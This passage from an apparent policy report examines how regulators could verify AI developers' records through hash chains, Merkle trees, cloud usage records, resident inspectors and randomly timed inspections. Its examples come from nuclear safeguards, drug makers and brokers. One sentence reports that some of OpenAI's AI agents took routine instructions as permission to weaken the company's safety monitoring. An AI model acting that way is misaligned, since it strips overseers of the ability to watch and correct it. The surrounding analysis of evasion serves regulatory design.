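Even a strong hash doesn't stop the developer from rewriting the log unnoticed if nobody else holds a copy. After changing run 3, the developer can recompute the last two hashes and show inspectors a consistent log. At an assumed ten million hashes a second, rebuilding a log of a billion entries would take under two minutes. Inspectors can detect the change only if someone outside the company has a copy of the original final hash. Starting in 1995, Surety, a company Haber and Stornetta founded, printed such a hash every week in *The New York Times*. Nobody could then rewrite the record unnoticed without also altering the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

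An AI developer could automatically send the latest hash of its log to the regulator. If it did so every ten minutes, it could rewrite at most the last ten minutes of the log unnoticed after learning that inspectors had arrived. A year of hourly hashes would take up only about 280 kilobytes.

Checking one old entry in a chain means recomputing every later hash. A Merkle tree, which Merkle (1987) described in *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function*, makes this quicker. The software combines entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. Under the same toy rule, runs 1 and 2 give 7 × 20 + 35 = 175, which shortens to 75. Runs 3 and 4 give 7 × 90 + 12 = 642, or 42. The root is 7 × 75 + 42 = 567, or 67. Changing run 3 from 90 to 30 would change the 42 to 22 and the root to 47.

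An inspector who holds the root 67 can check run 3 with only three numbers: run 3's 90, run 4's 12, and the 75 from the other pair. She never sees runs 1 and 2. A real tree hashes each entry before pairing it, so she would not see run 4 either, and a developer could prove one entry without revealing the rest of its research. Proofs stay short as the log grows. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that proving one entry was present in a log of 80 million took 3 kilobytes, while a simple chain might need 800 megabytes.

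The largest working example protects websites. A browser confirms that it has reached the real site by checking a digital certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves false certificates, including one for Google. Engineers at Google responded with a system of public logs, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) set out in the standard *Certificate Transparency*. Each log is a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs a statement of the root, the number of entries and the time. Anyone can ask for proof that a certificate is in the log, or that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. An AI regulator could make the second check without reading any entries.

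A dishonest developer could still keep two logs and send different roots to regulators in Brussels and London, so the regulators would have to compare roots or publish them. The developer could also delete the whole log. A regulator would then know, for example, that four million entries existed at nine o'clock and that the developer could no longer produce them. It could recover their contents only if the developer had deposited encrypted copies elsewhere, which takes little storage because logs are much smaller than checkpoints.

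### Integrity, completeness and truth

Hashes secure only a log's integrity, which means that nobody has changed or removed anything in it. They do not ensure that the log is complete, meaning that it contains everything it should, or true, meaning that each entry was right when somebody made it. If the developer in the example had done a fifth run on a separate cluster and never logged it, the root would still be 67 and every proof would succeed. If an engineer had entered 30 instead of 90 on the day of the third run, the root would have been 47 from the start, and every proof would still succeed.

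A tamper-evident log still makes lying harder. An engineer has to choose the false figure when she makes the entry, before she knows what inspectors will ask or what the cloud company's bill will show. If the bill later contradicts her, she cannot change the entry unnoticed. With an ordinary log, she could wait until a visit is announced and then change everything at once.

Certificate Transparency also deals with completeness, by making unlogged certificates useless. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that lack evidence of logging, so a certificate authority gains little by leaving one unlogged. A government could copy this by forbidding cloud companies to run a commercial model unless its hash was in a regulator's log. But that would work only for models that need someone else's cooperation, so a developer could still create a forbidden model on its own chips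 and never release it.

Logging the start of an activity can also reveal some omissions. Suppose a developer tests a model for a marker of sentience ten times, keeps the one reassuring result and deletes the other nine. If the software had to send the regulator an entry before each test began, inspectors would see ten starts and only one result.

### How drug makers and brokers keep records

Drug laboratories are similarly tempted to repeat a test until the product passes. The FDA's 1997 rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require secure, time-stamped audit trails showing when staff created, changed or deleted a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. In 2003 the FDA said it would enforce parts of these rules at its discretion, including the audit-trail requirement, but separate manufacturing rules still require laboratories to keep complete test data.

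FDA warning letters show how staff get around an audit trail. In 2015 the FDA wrote to the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Hisun about a laboratory where staff had deleted test data and someone had switched off an instrument's audit trail. In 2016 it told another Chinese company, Chongqing Lummy, that its analysts had set a computer's clock back and repeated tests, overwriting or deleting the first results. Sending a hash to the regulator would expose the false time, because the regulator's computer would record when the hash actually arrived, but it would not have recovered the tests deleted while the audit trail was off.

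The FDA usually has to visit, sometimes without notice, to find such things. An inspector can compare the files on the instrument with the official results and check whether the audit trail is running. A company with weeks of notice can switch the trail back on, but the trail will still lack entries for the time it was off. Even an announced visit to an AI developer can therefore expose a gap, provided that the developer cannot invent entries to fill it.

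The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has relied more on the storage itself. For years, under Rule 17a-4, brokers that kept required records electronically had to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023 they have been able to choose a system with a full audit trail instead. The system must show who changed or deleted a record and when, and must let officials recreate the original. A senior executive or an outside party must also promise to give the SEC access. A similar promise would help an AI regulator if its inspectors arrived while the only administrator was away.

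Such storage can fail through simple error. In 2019 JPMorgan's brokerage deleted about 47 million emails and other messages from early 2018. Its staff believed a supplier's settings protected every message the law required the brokerage to keep, but the supplier had not applied the settings to some of those messages. The SEC fined the brokerage $4 million in 2023. Regular test deletions, like those that could check a freeze, might expose such a mistake.

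Incomplete records have been a much more expensive problem for brokers. Many employees sent business messages on WhatsApp and personal phones, so the messages never entered the official archive. Between December 2021 and September 2024, the SEC charged more than 100 firms over missing messages and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. Engineers on a secret AI project could avoid official channels just as easily. The size of the penalties suggests that even closely supervised companies with unalterable archives may keep incomplete records for years.

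### Finding work that a developer did not log

To find work missing from a log, inspectors need to compare the log with something else. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that large data centres could send auditors anonymised reports on their use, and that inspectors could later check these reports against what they found on site. Belfield also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with a run that nobody had reported. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the work it was doing.

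Cloud companies are the cheapest outside source of records. Ansari rates 20 methods of overseeing AI hardware on a four-point scale and puts cloud companies' records in the top category, "currently deployable", because the companies already collect them for billing. These records could be combined with software that recognises AI training from power and network use. In one set of tests, such software was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

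An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive when training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were AI training, and the software misclassified 5% of each kind of job, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. It might do better in a data centre built for AI, where training is common, but inspectors could not use it to determine whether a training run was forbidden.

Chips could keep their own records. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters for operations and data transfers, but they were designed for finding faults, and users can access them through the chip's firmware. A regulator could use them if the developer cooperated. Stronger meters would need new hardware, which by one estimate would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Regulators therefore couldn't rely on them for at least five and a half years, and older chips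 would remain in use.

With hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key that its manufacturer built in to sign a statement of which code it has loaded. An outside party can check the signature without seeing the code or the model. Ansari reports that existing versions on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, while a large training run uses thousands. A small experiment might fit on one chip, but a developer that wanted to hide it would use a chip without attestation.

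Proof-of-training methods would test whether log entries are true. During a run, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals, records which training data it used between saves, and sends the regulator a hash of each saved copy. Later an inspector picks one interval, loads the copy from its start, repeats the training and compares the result with the next copy. Repeating 1% of a run would take about 1% of the original computing. Ansari says these methods still need research, and the check would normally take place on a cluster that both sides trust. The methods would not reveal a second run that the developer had not declared.

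Outside devices could help to find that second run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using network taps to intercept the data that chips exchange and check for traffic that does not fit the declared work. Technicians could add taps to existing data centres, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. The paper warns that chip-based and external monitoring will probably remain possible to evade until researchers solve several more problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is somewhat more optimistic about one design, a secure processor attached to an existing chip, and estimates that engineers could develop and test it in less than two years.

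| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | Computing missing from the developer's log | Deployable now, according to Ansari | Use its own data centre |
| Software that recognises training | Training disguised as other work | Deployable now with cooperative users, according to Ansari | Imitate another kind of work |
| Meters in chips | How much each chip has computed | Needs research and development, according to Ansari | Use older chips |
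| Hardware attestation | Which code a chip ran | Needs research and development for this use, according to Ansari | Use chips without it |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run produced the declared model | Needs research and development, according to Ansari | Leave a run undeclared |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Unsolved problems, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Keep the experiment inside one machine |
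| Whistleblowers | Projects missing from every record | Available now, but of uncertain effect | Tell only a few loyal people |

These ratings mostly concern treaties between states, which have the resources to attack the hardware. A national regulator might be able to use less secure hardware. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, and need not withstand every attack. If a company broke a seal on a monitoring device, the regulator could send inspectors the same day.

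Small projects are a harder problem for a sentience regulator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. None of the technical methods in the table would likely find a small forbidden program on an engineer's own computer.

Staff might know about a checkpoint that the developer has not declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will be effective, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes their effect as unclear. A tamper-evident log would make an employee's report easier to check. She could give the regulator the 64-character hash of a suspicious checkpoint. If the hash was missing from the log and inspectors later found a matching file, the developer could not claim to have declared the checkpoint.

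The developer's own software may also interfere with records. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Inspectors who stay and cameras that record

A regulator could also avoid the question of notice by keeping inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. The plant must give them the same immediate access that its regular employees have. Staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Guards at the Upper Big Branch mine gave that kind of warning.

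Resident inspectors can still miss a problem in front of them. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that, over a period of years, leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. An evaluator at an AI developer would find problems harder to spot, because a forbidden program looks like any other on a screen, with no visible sign like the rust that acid leaves. She would need her own account with permission to read the logs, and enough technical training to ask why a cluster was busy at the weekend.

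The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft is aimed at dangerous models and has one Republican backer. If it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If a sentience law used the same arrangement, evaluators could watch for suffering as well as threats to people, though they would probably give suffering less attention if their main job was to prevent an attack or an accident.

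Cameras can show inspectors what happened on days when they weren't there. Since 2018, slaughterhouses in England have had to film the areas where live animals are present and keep the footage for 90 days, and official vets can demand to see it. By the time a vet asks for the footage, workers cannot change how they behaved when it was filmed, so the visit could be announced as long as the slaughterhouse could not delete the recording. A tamper-evident log offers the same advantage.

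But ten cameras running eight hours a day produce 7,200 hours of footage in 90 days, which is too much to watch, so vets have to sample it or know which day to look at. The slaughterhouse also holds the footage and could blame a missing day on a faulty disk. At an AI developer, cameras would be most useful for recording hardware, because a camera in the server room would not show what the chips were computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave.

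### The gap in Iran

The IAEA's experience in Iran shows what happens when continuous monitoring stops. Under a 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, the agency monitored Iran's stored centrifuges and the manufacture of key centrifuge parts, and could enter the main enrichment plants daily on request. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the agreement (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

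Under an initial compromise between Iran and the IAEA, the agency's cameras kept recording but Iran held the data, which it would hand over once the parties had restored the agreement (Masterson, 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*). The cameras also needed new memory cards and batteries at least every three months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). The agency therefore depended on Iran both to let the cameras record and to preserve the recordings.

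In June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack hit a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran removed the four cameras there. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact, Bloomberg (2021) reported. The destroyed camera's recording unit and data storage were missing. Iran said the sabotage had destroyed the records, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the disappearance very strange.

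Iran then refused to let inspectors replace the cameras, saying it was investigating whether the attackers had used them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. Grossi rejected that idea. The two sides agreed on new cameras in December. By then, the workshop had been running again since August and had reportedly made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges, according to Masterson.

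Grossi insisted that nobody could tamper with the cameras, but even if he was right, that did not help once the storage unit had disappeared. The recordings had the same weakness as a log that only the developer holds. If each camera had sent its footage to Vienna as it recorded, the IAEA would still have had everything filmed before the attack.

In June 2022 Iran announced the removal of 27 monitoring cameras, leaving about 40 that it had accepted under a separate agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the agency had three to four weeks to restore its monitoring before the loss became a "fatal blow". According to The Iran Primer, he also warned that without the cameras Iran could make new centrifuges and move them to unknown places. Iran did not put the cameras back, and by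 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could never restore its "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges, an unbroken account of how many existed and where they were.

Inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants, so they still had good figures for uranium. Then Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. A year later, the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could give no information on the stockpile's size or whereabouts.

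In autumn 2025 Iran kept IAEA inspectors out of several undamaged facilities, even though the agency had asked to visit 14 days ahead. It admitted them to others. Satellite images later showed regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA could not check the material without going in. The agency normally aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of such uranium within a month. In November 2026, 17 months after the attacks began, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the attacks.

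If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the figures from June 2025, although some of the uranium may be buried under rubble. They have no recent baseline for centrifuges because they lost access to the workshops in February 2021. They could count every centrifuge in the declared plants and still not know how many Iran had made and put elsewhere.

A much shorter gap in monitoring would matter at an AI developer. In an hour, the developer could send a full trillion-parameter checkpoint abroad over a fast connection, and in a few weeks it could train and delete a smaller model. Restarting the log would not recover the missing records, so the regulator would have to take a new inventory of the developer's chips and checkpoints and treat any work from the missing period as unverified.

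A regulator could reduce the damage by telephoning as soon as a developer's hourly hash failed to arrive, and by sending inspectors the same day unless the cause was clear. Most missed hashes would probably come from network faults, so an automatic penalty would be unfair. But if a developer had many such faults, always while its largest cluster was busy, the regulator would have good grounds for a for-cause inspection.

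### Costs, capture and leaks

Employing evaluators costs far more than hashing records. Assuming an evaluator costs $300,000 a year, keeping two at each company during office hours would cost $600,000 a year, about as much as leaving the 12,288-chip cluster idle for a day. Keeping two on duty day and night would take about ten people and cost $3 million a year. A leading developer could afford that, but a five-person start-up could not, and it might be just as capable of building a small sentient program. For comparison, the IAEA estimated the cost of its extra monitoring in Iran at €10.4 million a year, including €4.6 million from outside its regular budget.

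Inspectors who work beside the same people for years may begin to see problems as the company does. This is called regulatory capture. The NRC normally limits a resident inspector's stay at one plant to seven years. An AI regulator might need a shorter limit, because developers can offer evaluators much higher salaries, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer may avoid writing a critical report. A ban on moving directly to an inspected company would help but would make evaluators harder to recruit.

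Monitoring can also leak secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that careless verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. Iran raised a similar concern in a letter to the IAEA, objecting to a US offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and stressing the need for confidentiality (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*). Inspectors do learn things that an enemy or a competitor would pay for, although a government may raise such worries as an excuse. A resident evaluator who could open every checkpoint would be an obvious target for spies.

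The regulator could limit that risk by collecting different kinds of record in different ways. Hashes could leave the site continuously, because outsiders can learn almost nothing from them if the software adds a random number to each short entry before hashing it. Without that number, they could hash every plausible run size and see which one matched. Evaluators could read the logs on the developer's machines without being able to copy them. Opening a checkpoint could require approval from two officials, and the log could record each approval so that the developer could also check what the inspectors had done.

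## Declaring first and inspecting at random

Inspecting a nuclear plant at random costs less than keeping inspectors on site. The operator reports every day what the plant has received and produced, without knowing whether anyone will come to check. Inspectors arrive on a few random days a year and test some of what the operator has reported. If the reports are right on those days, they are probably right for the rest of the year. A small team could oversee an AI developer in the same way, but only if the evidence lasts long enough for the team to find it.

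### How the mailbox works

A fuel factory may ship an item weeks before the next inspection, so inspectors who check only what is in the building learn little about what has left. A dishonest operator could also wait for inspectors to arrive and then write down correct figures for whatever they were about to measure. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) gives three conditions under which a random check supports a conclusion about everything the plant handled. Inspectors must have a chance of picking any item. The operator must declare what each item contains before it knows which ones inspectors will pick. The operator must also have no way of changing those items before inspectors measure them.

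To meet the first condition, the operator keeps each item on site for an agreed period, called the residence time, after declaring it, and inspectors plan enough possible visiting dates to cover every item. To meet the second, the operator files its figures in a "mailbox", a sealed computer that lets it add entries but not change them. To meet the third, inspectors need to reach the items quickly and put temporary seals on the ones they choose.

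Two researchers at the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory analysed the idea in 1984. The IAEA tried it in 1993 at a Westinghouse factory in South Carolina that made fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a nuclear reactor. Every day for six months, Westinghouse staff put a floppy disk into the mailbox with the latest records of finished assemblies, changes, packed assemblies and shipments. They also faxed the figures to Vienna. The mailbox's keyboard stayed inside a sealed metal case. About 95% of the entries for new assemblies arrived within three days.

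Inspectors made eight unannounced visits, although the nuclear term for them is "short-notice random inspections". On each visit they opened the case, copied the entries and ran a program that worked out which assemblies should still be in the building. There were about 160 on average, and about 24 of them were still within their planned residence time. The inspectors checked about three of these for gamma rays and made a more thorough measurement of about two with a neutron detector. They took about three hours from arrival to identify the assemblies they wanted.

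The routine was workable, but the factory did not always keep to it. The factory planned to hold assemblies for seven days, later reduced this to four, and sometimes needed to ship them sooner. About 20% of assemblies stayed four days or fewer. The mailbox entries also sometimes differed from the factory's own lists and from what was on the floor, because items were moving, some were out of reach and staff had made mistakes. Inspectors had to read source documents and question staff to understand the differences. The test included no deliberate cheating, so it could not measure how often the method catches it.

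*The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (Aronson and Gordon, 2000) describes a more demanding use of the method at a plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. From December 1997 to July 1998, inspectors checked that the plant was diluting highly enriched uranium that the United States no longer needed for national security. Staff worked around the clock and had to make an entry soon after connecting or disconnecting each cylinder of uranium. They agreed to leave cylinders connected for 18 to 186 hours, depending on their size and contents. Sealed equipment recorded the cylinders' weights while cameras monitored them, so a false entry would have had to match two other records to escape notice.

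The IAEA made five short-notice random inspections at Portsmouth and concluded with high confidence that the plant had diluted 3.7 tonnes, as the US government had declared. But the production staff made many errors in their entries, and the inspectors and the plant could not resolve a discrepancy for one cylinder. An AI regulator should expect innocent mismatches too, and could avoid many of them by having software make the entries.

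Declaring first and inspecting at random is now common at factories that make fuel from low-enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants*. Operators normally report deliveries on the same day and keep the material for an agreed minimum time before using it.

Inspectors can make fewer visits if each item has to stay on site longer. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated this trade-off for an enrichment plant, aiming for a 50% chance of detecting falsified cylinders. The plant would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days with six visits a year, or 11 days with 18 visits. They favoured 10 to 14 visits as a compromise between plant operators, who dislike long delays, and the IAEA, which dislikes extra trips. An AI developer would mind long holding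 times less than an enrichment plant does, because it can keep using a model while a copy sits in storage.

### The detection formula

Boyer and colleagues also asked how many random visits it would take to catch a plant that was enriching uranium without declaring it at all. They used this formula:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − T ÷ T₀)ʳ

Here *T* is the number of days the evidence is present, *T*₀ is the number of days the operator might cheat, and *r* is the number of random visits.

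In the example, the plant's operator has understated its capacity by 20% and uses the hidden part to make low-enriched uranium. Making a significant quantity, which the IAEA sets at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, takes 19 days, and undeclared cylinders are attached to the machines throughout. The operator would not risk this during the 14-day annual stocktake, when inspectors are certain to be there, so it has the other 351 days of the year to choose from.

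A visit on a random day has a 19 in 351 chance of finding the cylinders and a 94.6% chance of missing them. The chance that 13 visits all miss is 0.946 to the 13th power, or about 49%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51%. This just meets the IAEA's 50% target for low-enriched uranium, and 12 visits would fall slightly short. If the plant used less of its capacity for the secret work, the work would take more days, and inspectors could catch it with fewer visits.

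The number of visits matters less than what inspectors look for. In 2006 the IAEA visited enrichment plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year, but according to Boyer and colleagues, it had no way to detect undeclared production of low-enriched uranium on those visits.

The formula is correct only if each visit falls on a random day that the operator can't predict, the evidence is on site on all *T* days, and inspectors recognise it whenever they visit. It also requires that no evidence disappears between the announcement of the inspection and the moment the inspectors reach the machines. To cover that interval, Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras that the IAEA could switch on as an inspection began.

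### The same calculation for an AI developer

No regulator has applied this formula to AI, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose a developer carries out one forbidden 10-day training run at any time of year, so *T*₀ is 365. If the run leaves no trace once it ends, *T* is 10. Thirteen random visits a year would then have about a 30% chance of catching it, and four visits about a 10% chance.

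If the checkpoints and logs survive for another 90 days, *T* rises to 100, and the chance of detection becomes about 98% with 13 visits and 72% with four. Four visits with lasting evidence are therefore much better than 13 without it. The difference is even larger for a small program. If a forbidden experiment ran for one hour and left nothing behind, 13 visits would have about a 0.15% chance of coinciding with it, compared with about a 97% chance of finding it if the evidence survived for 90 days.

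These figures assume that nobody destroys the evidence during the warning time. Let *s* be the chance that it survives the warning time on any one visit. The formula becomes:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − sT ÷ T₀)ʳ

If *s* is 0.2, the developer erases the evidence on four visits out of five. A hundred days of evidence then count as only 20, and the detection probability falls from 98% to about 52%. If *s* is zero, the detection probability is zero however many visits inspectors make. A developer that can destroy every copy of an encryption key in a fraction of a second could bring *s* close to zero.

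| What happens to the evidence | *T* | *s* | 13 visits a year | 4 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts only as long as the run | 10 | 1 | 30% | 10% |
| It lasts 90 more days | 100 | 1 | 98% | 72% |
| It lasts 90 more days but survives only one warning in five | 100 | 0.2 | 52% | 20% |
| It lasts only as long as the run and survives only one warning in five | 10 | 0.2 | 7% | 2% |
| The developer always erases it in time | Any | 0 | 0% | 0% |

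### When the assumptions fail

The 98% assumes that the developer obeys a retention rule for a run it is illegally hiding. It would more likely delete everything on the tenth day, which brings the chance back down to 30%, or to 7% if it could also erase most of the evidence that inspectors came close to finding during the run. The rule would still let inspectors check the developer's declared runs, and punish it for deleting evidence of undeclared ones if they found out.

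Records outside the developer's control remove much of this weakness. If a cloud company keeps its usage records for 90 days, the developer cannot erase them, and they show for 100 days that someone used the chips. *s* is 1 for these records, but they would not include the model itself.

The formula also assumes that the outcome of each visit is independent of the others. Suppose instead that an *s* of 0.2 meant that one developer in five was always too slow to erase anything, while the other four always succeeded. More visits would then achieve very little. Even with 13 visits and 100 days of evidence, inspectors would catch only about 20% of the developers that cheated, compared with 52% if the outcomes were independent. Preparation probably matters more than luck, so the true figure may be closer to 20%. Outside records help here too, because even a well-prepared developer can't delete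 them.

Inspectors may also examine the evidence and fail to recognise it. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) distinguishes the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it as defective, and combines the two to get the detection probability. If inspectors recognised a forbidden checkpoint only half the time, with a new chance of recognising it on each visit, the 98% would fall to about 85%. If their test did not work on that type of model, they would miss it every time. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) surveys mathematical work on such "imperfect" inspections. An unreliable test for sentience would remain unreliable even with an independent record, but specialists could repeat the examination on a sealed copy when they had a better test.

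Predictable timing is easier to fix. A regulator that came every fourth Monday would make 13 visits a year but miss any 10-day run that started the day after a visit and left no trace. Inspectors who never worked at weekends would miss every short experiment run between Friday night and Sunday. At Portsmouth, inspectors could enter at any hour, including on holidays. Continuous outside records would also cover the days between visits, so a predictable timetable would do less damage.

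The method is weakest against a project at a site the regulator does not know about. The evidence is never present where inspectors go, so *T* is zero. Outside records might reveal the project, but only if it used rented chips.

### Why unpredictable visits deter

A developer that plans to break the rules also chooses when to do it. Mathematicians study such choices through inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces an "inspectee" who might gain from a violation. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims first to deter the violation and, if that fails, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

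In the simplest game, the inspector decides whether to visit and the developer decides whether to cheat. The developer cheats if it knows that no visit is coming and complies if it knows that one is, but the inspector has no need to visit a developer that will comply. Neither side can settle on one choice, because the other would take advantage of it. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that such games typically have a "mixed equilibrium", in which the players choose at random with particular probabilities.

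The developer's decision depends on the penalty as well as the chance of a visit. Suppose that it gains *G* from an undetected violation, loses *F* if inspectors catch it, and faces a detection probability *p*. On average, cheating loses money only if:

F > G × (1 − p) ÷ p

For the 10-day run that leaves no trace, 13 visits give a *p* of about 30%, so the penalty must be more than 2.3 times the gain. With four visits, it must be about 8.5 times the gain. The regulator could make nine fewer visits a year if it almost quadrupled the penalty. If evidence lasted 90 more days and always survived the warning time, 13 visits would make cheating unprofitable even if the penalty were only 2% of the gain.

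Heavier penalties can replace visits only up to a point, because a start-up with $5 million cannot pay a $50 million fine. A larger penalty also gives the developer more reason to prepare a way to erase evidence, which lowers *s* and therefore *p*.

A regulator can gain by announcing how it will inspect. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term leadership for an inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it. An AI regulator would announce the probability of a visit, not the date. Without a commitment, a regulator that believed everyone was complying might skip inspections to save money, and developers would soon notice. If the regulator had to honour a published probability, developers could not count on avoiding inspection.

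According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the best inspection scheme ideally leads the inspected party to behave legally. A successful inspectorate might therefore find almost no violations. Critics could take this as a sign that the visits were pointless, and the inspection results alone could not prove them wrong.

A fixed number of visits creates another problem, because the developer can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) discusses a model by Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods to cover. In the smallest case, the inspector has one visit to use in either half of the year, and the developer may cheat once. The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. If the inspector visits in the first half, the developer can cheat safely in the second.

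The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first half with probability one-third, and otherwise to save the visit for the second. If the developer cheats in the first half, the inspector's average score is ⅓ − ⅔, or −⅓. If the developer waits, it can cheat safely one time in three and has to comply the other two, so the average is again −⅓. The developer therefore gains nothing by favoring either half. An inspector who tossed a coin would visit too often in the first half, and a developer could exploit that by waiting.

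An AI regulator could avoid the counting problem by having a computer draw lots every morning, with a 13 in 365 chance (about 3.6%) of a visit that day. The chance of catching a 10-day run would still be about 30%, but the developer couldn't use past visits to predict the next one. The regulator would need flexible staffing, because the number of visits would range from about 6 to 20 in most years.

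The inspectorate would also need more than one team. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* models a single inspector facing many inspectees who interact with each other, as AI developers might well do. If the only team were busy at one company, that company could tell the others that they were safe for the day. Executives of Indian drug companies shared news of FDA inspections in this way.

### An inspection of an imaginary developer

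Suppose a company called Larkfield has a licence to train models that might be sentient. It rents 2,000 chips and trains models with 100 billion parameters, whose full checkpoints take 1.4 terabytes each. It saves a checkpoint every three hours and the law requires it to keep each one for 90 days, so it has 720 in storage, or about 1,000 terabytes.

At six every evening, Larkfield's software sends the regulator a list of the day's eight checkpoints. Each entry gives the file's hash, location and training run, and the chip-hours that run has used. The regulator's computer records when the list arrived and returns a receipt. Larkfield can file a correction later, but it cannot withdraw the original entry. After filing the list, Larkfield may delete checkpoints more than 90 days old.

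One Tuesday morning in March, a random draw selects Larkfield for inspection. Two inspectors and a storage engineer copy the company's declared entries before leaving their office, so they know which 720 checkpoints should be at Larkfield. They arrive at 9:30. By 9:55, an administrator has blocked every account that can delete files or destroy keys while the engineer watches the screen, so the company has had 25 minutes of warning.

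Nuclear inspectors measure only a sample because each measurement takes so long. Larkfield's storage can supply 100 gigabytes a second, so inspectors there need just under three hours to hash all 724 checkpoints they find.

| Result | Checkpoints | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In storage, with a hash that matches a filed entry | 718 | None needed |
| In storage, saved since Monday evening's filing | 5 | Not yet due; Larkfield files their hashes on the spot |
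| In storage, with a hash that matches no entry | 1 | An engineer says it is an old backup |
| Filed but missing from storage | 2 | A disk failed in January, and Larkfield reported it that day |

The inspectors check the repair invoice for the disk and accept that explanation. They also confirm that the five new checkpoints continue a declared run.

A matching hash proves that a file is the one Larkfield declared, but not that Larkfield described it truthfully. The inspectors choose 20 of the 718 matching checkpoints at random, and specialists load them and find that all 20 fit their descriptions. If Larkfield had misdescribed 5% of the 718 checkpoints, a random sample of 20 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

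That leaves the supposed backup, dated 20 February. The engineer says it is a declared checkpoint saved in a different format. This could be true, because the same weights in another format would have a different hash. The specialists load both files, compare the weights, and find that they are completely different.

The inspectors then check the cloud company's records. All 2,000 chips were busy for the ten days before 20 February, which makes 480,000 chip-hours. Larkfield's entries for those days account for only 240,000. The other half apparently went to work that Larkfield did not declare.

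The inspectors seal a copy of the file and have Larkfield deposit the encryption key with a court. They arrange to return in April, on a date Larkfield knows, with specialists who will search the model for markers of sentience. The inspectors can already show that Larkfield failed to declare the model, but the specialists may never be able to say whether it could feel anything.

If someone at Larkfield had used those 25 minutes to delete the file, the inspectors would have found 723 checkpoints, each with a good explanation. But 240,000 chip-hours would still have been unaccounted for, giving the inspectors a reason to ask the engineers what the other thousand chips were used for in February.
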